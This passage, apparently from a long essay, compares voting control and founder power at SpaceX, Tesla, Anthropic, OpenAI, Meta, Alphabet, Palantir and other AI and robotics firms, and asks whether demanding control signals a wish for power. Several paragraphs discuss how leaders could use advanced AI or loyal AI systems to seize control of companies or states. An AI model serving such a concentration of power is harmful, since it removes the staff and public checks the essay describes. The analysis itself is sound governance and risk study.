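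Musk would not have wanted this exchange if he cared only about money. Votes alone are also an unlikely motive, because the exchange raised his share of them by less than one percentage point when he already had more than 80 percent. SpaceX's board decides his pay, and the exchange may have been meant to make that pay look harder to earn before outside investors arrived. Musk may also have agreed to it because he believes in data centres in orbit.

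### The proposed merger with Tesla

On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October 2026, Musk disclosed that Tesla and SpaceX had each set up a special committee of directors to examine a merger. He has called himself a "conflicted party" and says he has stayed out of the committees' discussions, according to Hindustan Times' *Tesla-SpaceX merger*, though he has publicly said the idea has "a lot of merit". Denholm leads Tesla's committee. UA.News names the other members as Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, who also recommended his interim award in 2025, and Jack Hartung.

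Musk has withdrawn from the talks, but CNA's *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* reports that SpaceX says any deal would still need his approval. The committees can negotiate without him, but they know he can veto whatever they agree on.

Tesla and SpaceX have considered having SpaceX buy Tesla or creating a new parent company to own both. Tesla's shareholders would probably receive shares instead of cash. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37 percent of the combined company and hold 56 percent of its votes. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports other estimates that he would hold 57 to 58 percent of the votes.

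Those estimates look low if SpaceX were to pay for Tesla with new shares of its existing Class A stock. Suppose SpaceX is worth $2 trillion and Tesla $1.5 trillion, and SpaceX pays Tesla's shareholders the market price. SpaceX would issue about 9.8 billion Class A shares, about 2 billion of them to Musk. He would then have about 55 billion of 73 billion votes, or 75 percent. If SpaceX paid 35 percent above the market price, he would still have about 73 percent.

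Musk has 85 percent of SpaceX's votes and 20 percent of Tesla's. The average, weighted by the value of each company, is 57 percent, and some analysts may have reached their figures this way. A merger would give him that share only if its terms gave Tesla's shareholders more votes per dollar of stock than Class A shares carry. By any of these calculations, though, Musk would have a majority of the votes in a company that owned Tesla, without first having to meet the targets in Tesla's pay plan.

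A merger would need approval from holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, which Musk has called a "quite high hurdle". Tesla had 3.95 billion shares in October, according to *Assemblée générale de Tesla* (2026) in Tesla Mag, a French magazine for Tesla owners, so about 1.98 billion would have to be in favour. That count appears to include Musk's 424 million unearned shares from the 2025 plan.

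If Musk voted his other 696 million shares for the merger, it would need about 1.28 billion more shares in favour. At 70 percent turnout among the remaining holders, that is about 65 percent of their votes. Roughly 71 percent supported his pay plan in November 2025, so a merger could pass with slightly less support than that. If the proxy holder also voted Musk's unearned shares in favour, 43 percent of the other votes would be enough. If nobody voted any of Musk's shares, earned or unearned, nearly every other vote cast at that turnout would have to support the merger.

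A merger with SpaceX was not on the agenda when Tesla's shareholders met on 3 December 2026. CNA reported that Denholm told them the two companies were making progress but had not reached an agreement and could not guarantee one. Musk did not mention the merger, according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The article also cites media reports that the companies hoped to settle terms before Christmas. They still had no agreement on 4 December. A shareholder vote would come after one, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

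### Musk's stated limit against his conduct

At SpaceX, nobody can overturn Musk, who has 83 percent of the votes. At Tesla, he explained his limit of 25 percent by saying that others should be able to remove him if he went insane. He could go insane just as easily while running SpaceX, which now also develops AI and plans to run it in orbit. If he believed in this safeguard as a general principle, SpaceX's removal clause would be very hard to explain.

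The best defense of Musk is that he founded SpaceX in 2002 and controlled it long before June 2026. Nobody who bought shares in the offering lost a vote they had previously held. SpaceX disclosed on the first page of its filing that Musk would decide matters put to shareholders, and anyone who disliked those terms could decline to buy. At Tesla, he was asking existing shareholders to give up some of their influence, so it was reasonable to ask for less. On this view, he limited his request out of courtesy to Tesla's shareholders and never promised to apply that limit to a company he already controlled.

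This is a good defence of the terms as a bargain, since investors had a choice, even though they have objected to them. It explains less about what Musk wants. He could have given up much of his formal control at SpaceX while losing very little in practice, and his decision to keep it suggests that he values it.

If every Class B share had become an ordinary share at the offering, Musk would have had about 40 percent of the votes, excluding the unearned shares. If holders had voted 70 percent of the other shares, his opponents would have needed about 97 percent of those votes to defeat him on an ordinary question. He would not have lost any money, since the two classes receive the same dividends. Shareholders could still have removed him if he had gone mad and nearly all of them could see it. This is close to what he said he wanted at Tesla, and he could have had it without serious risk to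 his job or his plans for Mars.

He may have worried about dilution. SpaceX expects to need enormous amounts of capital, and if it keeps issuing shares, a 40 percent holder will eventually hold 25 percent. That would be a reason for some extra votes, or for a sunset clause with a long term. It is a weaker reason for a clause under which only he can remove himself, and it doesn't explain why he needed another 13 billion votes on shares he hadn't earned.

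The reply is also weaker in a merger. Tesla's shareholders bought into a company with one vote per share, where Musk had told them in writing that they should be able to overturn him. They can reject the deal or sell their shares, but if it passes on terms like SpaceX's, even those who voted against it would lose the power to remove him. Because no merger can go ahead without his approval, Musk could prevent this by insisting that the combined company let its other shareholders dismiss him, or by accepting ordinary shares in place of his Class B shares. With about 37 percent of the business, he would still have a larger share of the votes than he ever asked for at Tesla.

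## Who controls other AI and robot companies

Musk holds SpaceX's votes alone, and only he can remove himself as its chief executive. Founders of other AI companies have control on different terms, and their percentage of the votes is a poor measure of how secure they are. A group or an institution may hold the votes, and someone else may be able to get the chief executive dismissed. New shares may dilute the votes, and the votes may also expire or depend on the holder keeping a financial stake.

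Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, differs from SpaceX on most of these points. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### Anthropic's single share for seven founders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on the prospectus the company filed on 26 October. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no votes except where the law requires them. NDTV Profit reports that employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Classes F and T have one share each, and the holders of those two shares have most of the power.

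The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. The share has no economic value, but it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of some directors.

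Ordinary super-voting shares each carry a fixed number of votes, so their weight falls as a company issues new stock. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the number of votes on the Class F share instead rises with the number of Class A votes. To keep 50.1 percent of the vote, the Class F share must carry about 1.004 votes (0.501 ÷ 0.499) for every Class A vote.

The founders also own Class A shares, which each can vote independently. Financial Express reports that each founder kept around 240 million after the public offering, or 3.2 percent of Class A and 1.6 percent of all votes. Seven such holdings add about 11 percentage points to the 50.1 percent, so the founders cast about 61 percent of the votes when they all agree.

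The founders' share of the company's value is much smaller. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, and Lichtenberg says these were about 5 percent of the company. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, of which each founder owns roughly 1.4 percent and the seven together about 10 percent. Before the filing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent, already one of the smallest in decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

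The founders' stakes should shrink further, to about 2 percent of the company in total, because each of the seven has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. Ordinary super-voting shares, with ten votes each, would then give them about a third of the votes if the recipients of their gifts held one-vote shares. With the Class F share, they keep a majority. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

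By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, such a small stake would give the founders little financial reason to avoid decisions that cost other shareholders money. The founders' pledges make them less likely to use their votes to enrich themselves, but they could still use them to pursue something other shareholders don't want.

### When the founders disagree or leave

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally decide how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need more votes. Dario Amodei therefore can't use the 50.1 percent unless at least three other founders agree with him.

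If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided there is a quorum. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes go against a proposal, 60 percent of the Class F votes do too, and it fails. The Class A shareholders therefore decide the question in a deadlock, though the founders own more than a fifth of Class A. A deadlock would probably happen only if a founder abstained or left, because seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote.

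The Class F share has no time limit, as Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes. It begins to lapse once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews's account of the final prospectus. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

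This makes the sunset clause fairly weak. Four founders could leave without triggering it, and two of the remaining three would then be a majority. Those two could direct 50.1 percent of the votes for as long as all three stayed.

Public shareholders would not gain quick control of Anthropic's board even after the Class F share lapsed. The board would then become staggered, as Tesla's is, according to KSL, which carried a Reuters report on the filing.

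### The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust cannot vote on general shareholder matters, and its share does not expire.

Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, but in October 2026 it had four. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

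Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted the trust. American law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, weigh the public interest against profit, but it makes them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic intended the trust to fill that gap.

Anthropic chose the first trustees itself. Serving trustees appoint later ones, much as the directors of a hospital might, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Only Shah remains from the original five, so other trustees chose most of the current ones. But Anthropic still has a say, because the trustees consult it on appointments, as it said when Fontaine joined. Its founders also helped to pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of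 Law, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help to preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the public offering, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise. Much more detail is public now. Libnanews reports that the Class T rights have their own conditions for amendment, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires several parties to agree. Without such conditions, the objection would be stronger now, because the founders could use their new majority to outvote everyone else on a proposal to weaken the trust.

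Anthropic's first confidential draft of the prospectus contained no founder share and left the trust as the main instrument of control, according to Legal 500. The company added the Class F share, which gives the founders their majority, in a later draft. The trust could already protect a majority of the board from investors, so the new share must have been meant for the three remaining seats and for general shareholder votes.

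### What each group at Anthropic can do alone

The founders can win any general shareholder vote on their own. They can elect three of the seven directors and reject a merger or a change to the charter. They can't complete a merger alone, because Delaware law requires the board to approve one before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. A sale of Anthropic would therefore need the support of both the founders and at least some directors chosen by the trust.

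The trust can change a majority of the board but, as NDTV Profit notes, it can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. The founders couldn't use the Class F share to stop this, because it has no vote on those four seats. On paper, Amodei's job is much less secure than Musk's at SpaceX, even though Amodei and his co-founders control more than half the votes.

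His security depends on the trustees. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they can intervene only through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Removing a founder who runs the company would be a drastic step for outsiders whose predecessors the company selected.

Anthropic's executives also help choose its directors. The trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and KSL reports that the company used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

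Class A shareholders can do very little alone. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". They can decide a general question if the founders are deadlocked, but they still can't choose the trust's four directors. They can also sell their shares or go to court.

### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, through super-voting shares. On 1 October 2026 he owned 13.4 percent of the company but had 60.6 percent of the votes, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. He held about 341 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and very few Class A shares, which carry one. Because he has a majority of the votes, other shareholders can't remove him as chief executive.

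When Meta sells ordinary shares, it can dilute Mark Zuckerberg's voting power, whereas share sales at Anthropic don't dilute its founders' votes. In October 2026, Meta announced a plan to prevent this dilution by creating Class C shares with no votes. Every shareholder would receive one for each share they already owned, and Meta would then sell more Class C shares to pay for AI.

Zuckerberg's voting majority was in little danger without the Class C shares. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reported that Meta planned to raise $60 billion by selling them. Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reported that shareholders suing over the plan estimated he could immediately sell 20 percent of his Class C shares for nearly $24 billion. That implies a price of about $350 per Class C share, or $700 per share before the split. If Meta instead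 raised the $60 billion by selling Class A shares at $700, his share of the votes would fall from 60.6 to about 59.7 percent. Meta would have to sell about 1.2 billion Class A shares, worth more than $800 billion, to bring him below half.

The plan would matter more if Zuckerberg sold shares himself. He could sell a tenth of his total stake as Class C shares without losing any votes. The rest of his Class C shares would carry restrictions meant to stop him from selling much more without giving up influence.

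In return, a committee of Meta's directors had asked for a sunset clause that would have converted Zuckerberg's Class B shares into ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. Zuckerberg indicated that he would not support such a clause, or any other step that would take away his voting control. He can therefore keep his special votes indefinitely, even after leaving his job, though he loses them on shares he sells to outsiders. Meta has agreed not to issue the Class C shares while the lawsuit continues, and a Delaware court is due to begin the trial on 19 April 2027.

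Google did something similar when it announced non-voting Class C shares in April 2012. It settled a shareholder lawsuit in 2013 and distributed the shares in April 2014. Under the settlement, it paid Class C holders $522 million in 2015 because their shares had traded for less than Class A shares.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, still has this structure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In 2025 each founder had roughly a quarter of all votes, and together they had slightly more than half, so neither could control Alphabet without the other. Neither has an executive job that the votes could protect. They stopped running Alphabet in December 2019, when Sundar Pichai became its chief executive, but remained on the board. Together they could elect directors who would dismiss Pichai, and he has far too few votes to prevent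 it.

Page and Brin's votes therefore give them something other than job security as chief executive. They may want to guide the company's plans, protect what they built from a hostile buyer, or simply remain in charge. Their motive is harder to tell because they already had the votes and didn't need a new bargain with shareholders to keep them.

### Palantir and Unitree

Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies, has a class of founder shares that resembles Anthropic's Class F. It benefits three of Palantir's founders, Stephen Cohen, Peter Thiel and chief executive Alex Karp. Their Class F shares carry as many votes as needed to bring their combined total to 49.999999 percent of the vote. Any two of the three can decide how to vote the whole block, so Karp needs Cohen or Thiel to agree with him.

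Holding slightly less than half the votes makes almost no practical difference to the founders' control, because opponents would need nearly every other share to outvote them. The founders can also exclude some of their own shares from the calculation, which can take their total above half.

To use these votes, Palantir's founders and certain affiliates must together hold at least 100 million shares, only about 4 percent of the company. As long as they stay above that number, they can sell shares, and the company can issue new ones, without reducing the founders' combined voting power. The votes have no fixed end date.

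China's rules are stricter. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, applied to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock market for technology companies. It allows shares with up to ten votes each, but their holders must be directors and own at least 10 percent of the company's voting shares. The extra votes end if a holder dies, leaves office or transfers the shares, and they don't count on certain matters, including mergers and charter changes.

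Any special votes held by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, would have to meet those conditions. Several are close to what Meta's directors asked Zuckerberg to accept. Under these rules, a founder can use the votes to stay in office but loses them after leaving, unlike Page and Brin, who kept theirs. The founder also can't use them to force through a merger that most other shareholders oppose.

### OpenAI's foundation

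The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company that runs OpenAI's commercial business since October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns only 26 percent of that company but can appoint and remove all of its directors.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received no equity in the October 2025 restructuring. Shares alone would not have made his job safe, because ordinary shareholders can't choose OpenAI's directors, however large their stakes.

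Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the two are not fully separate. If the foundation's directors dismissed the company's, they would largely be dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. His committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

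The legal power to fire a chief executive can have little effect in practice, as OpenAI's board found. It fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Altman had no super-voting shares, but he was protected because the company's staff and backers were unwilling to go on without him.

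Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they tried to replace Dario Amodei. It might be harder for them, because the co-founders also hold senior jobs and would still control the general shareholder votes afterwards.

### Nvidia and Microsoft

Two of the most important companies in AI have no super-voting shares. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models. Jensen Huang, who co-founded it in 1993 and has been its chief executive since, holds between 3 and 4 percent of its shares and about the same percentage of its votes. If holders of 70 percent of the other shares voted, his opponents would need about 53 percent of those votes to defeat him, compared with 68 percent to defeat Musk at Tesla.

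Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is a hired manager who owns far less than 1 percent of the company. Microsoft's shareholders can replace the whole board at an annual election.

Neither man has needed special votes to stay in charge of a company that makes very large, long-term investments in AI. But both have had excellent results, and a founder might reasonably want protection for the years when results are poor. Huang's record shows that a founder can lead an AI company for decades while ordinary shareholders remain free to remove him, but not whether he would have kept super-voting shares if he could have done so without paying for them.

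Tesla and SpaceX complete the comparison:

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Can new shares dilute the votes? | When special votes end | Do they require an economic stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly have 50.1% on general matters; a trust elects four of seven directors | The board, most of which the trust elects | No | For the founders, after fewer than three remain for 90 days and a further 450 days pass; for the trust, no set date | Not a proportionate one for the founders; none for the trust |
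| OpenAI | A foundation appoints every director | The board, which the foundation can replace | Board appointments don't depend on the foundation's percentage | No set date | The foundation owns 26%, but its power over the board is not proportionate to that |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.6% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Yes, but non-voting shares would prevent it | When he sells the shares to outsiders | Yes |
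| Alphabet | Page and Brin, just over half together in 2025 | The board, which Page and Brin can replace together | Yes, but non-voting shares prevent it | When they sell the shares to outsiders | Yes |
| Palantir | Three founders jointly, just under half | The board, which the founders can almost always replace | No, while they meet the minimum holding | No set date | Yes, 100 million shares between them |
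| Nvidia and Microsoft | All shareholders, one vote per share | The board, which shareholders can replace | Yes | No special votes | Yes |
| Tesla | All shareholders, one vote per share; Musk has about 20% | The board, which shareholders can replace slowly | Yes | No special votes | Yes, except for any unearned shares he can vote |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 83% | Only Musk, through his Class B shares | Yes, but not enough to threaten his majority | No set date | Only partly, because he can vote shares he has not earned |

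## The case that demanding control shows a wish for power

Musk can stay in charge of SpaceX against the wishes of every other shareholder. Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of their company but have a majority of the votes on general matters. Many people look at arrangements like these and conclude that the founders want power. Since votes can also protect a founder's job or plans, that conclusion needs an argument:

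1. The founder insists on control and gives something up to get it.
2. Control of a company with very capable AI or a great many robots is power over other people, and not only over a business.
3. The founder makes this connection himself.
4. Safeguards that didn't depend on one person were available, and the founder passed them over.
5. A wish for power therefore explains the demand better than any other motive.

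The premises make the conclusion more likely but don't prove it. Someone could accept them all and still think another motive explains the demand equally well.

Most of the prominent critics of founder control object to the control itself, whatever the founder's reasons for wanting it. They don't argue that demanding control shows a wish for power.

### Investors' objections to SpaceX's terms

Three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), wrote *Letter to SpaceX re* on 13 May 2026, a week before the company published its filing. They represented the pension funds of New York City, New York State and California's public employees, which together manage more than $1 trillion. They objected to super-voting shares with no end date, the clause under which only Musk can remove himself, compulsory arbitration, and the rule that shareholders need 3 percent of the company to sue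 on its behalf. They were relying on press reports, but Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’*, found that the filing contained every provision they had criticised.

The officials also explained that they couldn't refuse to buy SpaceX shares, because much of their money follows stock market indices. Once SpaceX joined those indices, their funds would own it whatever its terms. This weakens the defence that SpaceX's investors freely accepted a bargain.

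The Council of Institutional Investors sent a second letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), on 9 June, three days before trading began. It raised many of the same points and added others. To put a proposal to a vote, a SpaceX shareholder must have held 3 percent of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of 67 percent of the votes. The council also complained that many early investors could sell within months of the offering. Buyers can sue over false statements in a share offering only if they can trace their shares to it, which becomes practically impossible once other shares enter the market.

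That last complaint has little to do with Musk's control, since he agreed not to sell his own shares for 366 days. It shows that the council cares about protecting investors. The council accepted that founder-led companies can create great value, and said its concern was "with accountability to shareholders". Neither letter claims that Musk wants power. The pension officials come closest, describing a pattern across Tesla and SpaceX of moving his pay outside the usual checks, relocating to states that limit shareholders' remedies and protecting him from removal.

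Legal scholars have also focused mostly on accountability and the risks to investors. Dorothy Lund of Columbia Law School told Axios (*Musk declares himself CEO for life*, 2026) that she couldn't see where accountability at SpaceX would come from. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn that Musk could take an outsized share of the company's value, become a worse leader with age, sell most of his stake while keeping control, or spend his time elsewhere. These risks would matter to an investor even if Musk had no interest in power.

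In an earlier article, *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel come closer to identifying a motive by asking why a founder would choose terms that make his own company less valuable. They answer that Musk, with 40 percent of the equity, would come out ahead if the terms gave him $100 million in private benefits and cost all the shareholders together $200 million. These benefits would come from pay awards, deals with his other companies and business opportunities he could take for himself. Their explanation therefore requires only an interest in money. The article discloses that Bebchuk was an expert in the lawsuit over Musk's Tesla pay.

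Charles Elson, the founding director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, criticised Musk's threat to build AI outside Tesla. 21st Century Chronicle quotes him as saying that doing so without the company's permission would be illegal, because executives may not take for themselves an opportunity that belongs to the company. His *Amicus Curiae Brief of Charles M. Elson in Support of Appellee* (2025) later supported the shareholder side in the appeal over Musk's pay. Elson's objection to the threat concerned Musk's legal duty, not his motive. SpaceX's charter largely removes that duty by letting Musk keep business opportunities that come to the company. Musk might have wanted this for the money, or to move projects between his companies without asking anyone.

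### Writers who infer a motive

Critics who use stronger language don't always make a stronger claim about founders' motives. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, calls SpaceX's structure "corporate Caesarism" and worries about its effect on democracy, but his central point is that shareholders can tolerate powerful executives only if someone can replace the bad ones. Mukunda, in *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance*, suggests "God Emperor" as a title for Musk, but argues that leaders decide better when others can challenge them. He also points out that Steve Jobs needed no special protection at Apple. A founder might draw the opposite lesson from Jobs, who lost a power struggle with Apple's chief executive in 1985 and left the company for more than a decade.

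Electrek infers a motive from the way Musk first spoke of "control" over robots and then softened the word. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk is building a form of capitalism* makes a similarly strong claim. It says that the "real prize" of the Tesla pay plan was votes, and that Musk has assembled structures "designed to make him answerable to no one". It predicts that he will use this freedom to spend investors' money on Mars, robots, AI or whatever else satisfies his ambition. That would be power over shareholders, since he would get his way despite their resistance, but it wouldn't by itself be power over anyone outside the company.

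*Elon Musk’s latest power grab*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, presents the 2025 plan at Tesla as a way to double Musk's votes. Another article from the institute explains his wish for control as a defence against hedge funds that buy into successful companies to extract their profits. The two readings can both be right, because a person defending a company against raiders and a person grabbing power would each ask for more votes.

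*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) considers the risk to people outside the company. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, and it counts the leaders of AI companies among those best placed to try. It doesn't claim that a founder who asks for voting control is planning a coup.

### From votes to AI models and robots

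A founder's votes give him power over the public only if he can get the company's machines to do what he wants despite resistance from everyone in between. He uses his votes to choose directors, who choose the chief executive. The chief executive directs the managers who decide which employees can use an AI model, how it behaves and what goes into the next software update, which changes what the robots do. Other people can interfere at each step.

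Directors have legal duties to the company, and courts can enforce them. That check is weaker at SpaceX, where few shareholders could sue. The investment research firm Morningstar also found SpaceX's board friendly to Musk, according to the National Law Review.

The chief executive's control over the software depends on holding that office, and votes are no substitute. A shareholder with 30 percent of the votes and no job at the company can't instruct an engineer, and may never learn what the company is training its models to do. But a chief executive with hardly any votes can direct the whole staff until the board removes him.

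Tesla's investment in xAI shows how little shareholders' votes can count against a company's board and executives. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal to invest in xAI, which Musk then controlled. Occhino (2026), in *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’*, reports about 1.06 billion shares in favour, 916 million against and more than 473 million abstaining. Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43 percent. The following January Tesla disclosed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI anyway. The decision lay with Tesla's board and executives, and the failed vote didn't bind them, though this doesn't prove that Musk ordered the investment.

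A founder who also runs the company can gain leverage by threatening to leave. Axios' *Tesla chair* (2025) reported that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected his pay plan. An investor with the same number of shares but no job at Tesla could only have threatened to sell them.

People below the chief executive write, test and release changes to an AI model or a fleet of robots. They can refuse, resign or alert the authorities. Some companies add a formal check, such as the OpenAI committee that can halt a model's release.

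Customers have more protection against a robot they own than against an AI model that runs on the maker's computers. The maker can change the model for every user at once, and they can do little except stop using it. Someone who has bought a robot can switch it off or disconnect it, though it may work badly without the maker's software. If a company owns and operates its robots itself, fewer outsiders can do this.

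Governments can order recalls, forbid sales and prosecute executives. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the federal safety regulator questioned the safeguards on their Autopilot driving system. Tesla fixed the cars by sending them new software, which shows that the company could alter them all remotely and that a government agency could make it do so.

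The premise that control of such a company is power over other people is therefore true only if the founder has an executive position as well as votes, staff cooperate, the company can still control its machines after delivery, and the government can't or won't step in. Musk's position and votes at SpaceX are more secure than almost anyone's, but the million robots in his Tesla pay plan are still a target.

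Chief executives may not always need cooperative staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators have depended on many other people to carry out their orders. They fear that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might have refused. If they are right, one of the public's main protections against a chief executive will weaken as companies hand more work to AI.

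### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI has already had a confrontation between directors with full legal authority and a chief executive with little voting power. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of its non-profit parent (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman, the other two directors, from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could overrule them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board, and Altman held no equity.

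Brockman resigned the same day. The directors appointed an interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with another. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that a collapse would have ruined. By the end of 21 November the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and all of them except D'Angelo lost their seats.

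OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Altman but not to make 700 people work for someone else. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead concludes that Altman increasingly holds operational power at OpenAI, because many people who sit on both its boards joined after he returned.

Formal authority still counted for something, and everyone involved behaved as though control of the board was worth having. The employees' letter demanded that the directors resign, and much of the bargaining that week was over who would sit on the new board. Altman came back without a seat and regained one only in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed the affair. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although it didn't think Altman's conduct had required them to fire him.

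Altman also won because nearly everyone whose help the directors needed trusted him more than them. If the staff had not objected, or Microsoft had backed the directors, he would have lost his job. A founder who has lost the trust of employees and investors has only his votes to protect him, so votes are most valuable to him when other people most want him gone. This is a point in favour of reading the demand for control as a wish for power, though a founder who merely feared an unjust dismissal would value votes for the same reason.

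AI could also change how another such crisis ends. A company that no longer needed most of its engineers could ignore their threat to resign. Whoever had the legal right to choose the directors would then be in a much stronger position, whether the staff were trying to save a good chief executive or stop a bad one.

### Safeguards the founders turned down

Levine and colleagues asked SpaceX for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause of no more than seven years. They also wanted a separate chair, a majority of independent directors on the board, and an end to any rule that required Musk's consent to his own removal. Large deals with Musk's other companies would have needed approval from shareholders with no ties to him. SpaceX went public a month later with its super-voting shares and removal clause intact.

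Each safeguard a founder turns down is evidence of a different motive. Musk turned down a seven-year limit that would have left him in full control until 2033, so he evidently wanted control for longer. Either a wish for power or a plan to settle Mars would explain this.

The removal clause adds less to Musk's control than it seems to, because even without it he could replace any directors who dismissed him. Bebchuk told Reuters that controlling shareholders usually rely on that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The clause prevents directors he has chosen from suddenly dismissing him. After the firing at OpenAI, a founder could reasonably fear this, and the clause suits someone who wants security of office. It also takes away the directors' best chance to act quickly if he did "go insane".

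A separate vote on deals with Musk's other companies would have threatened neither his job nor his plans for Mars. Refusing it makes most sense as a way to protect his money or his freedom to trade between his businesses. SpaceX bought about $131 million worth of Tesla's Cybertrucks in 2025, according to the National Law Review. The limits on lawsuits also have an obvious origin. The Tesla shareholder who persuaded a judge to cancel Musk's 2018 award owned nine shares, far too few to bring such a case at SpaceX.

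None of the pension officials' proposals would have limited what anyone could tell an AI model or a robot to do. A founder worried about the misuse of a robot army could propose such limits, such as requiring several people to approve any change to what the robots are allowed to do, having outsiders inspect the software, or ensuring that owners can always shut their robots down. These rules would restrain his successors, hostile shareholders and himself. More votes for Musk make the robots safer only if Musk is the right person to influence them. His emphasis on votes is some of the better evidence that he wants power, although he could want both votes and rules, and a pay plan was an unlikely place for rules about software.

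Anthropic's founders adopted a safeguard that depends less on them personally, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They later gave themselves a voting majority. Money is a poor explanation for that, because they have pledged to give away most of their shares. The remaining explanations are that they want to protect the company's mission, or that they want power, which they would have to share among seven people.

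### What Musk's words and sacrifices add

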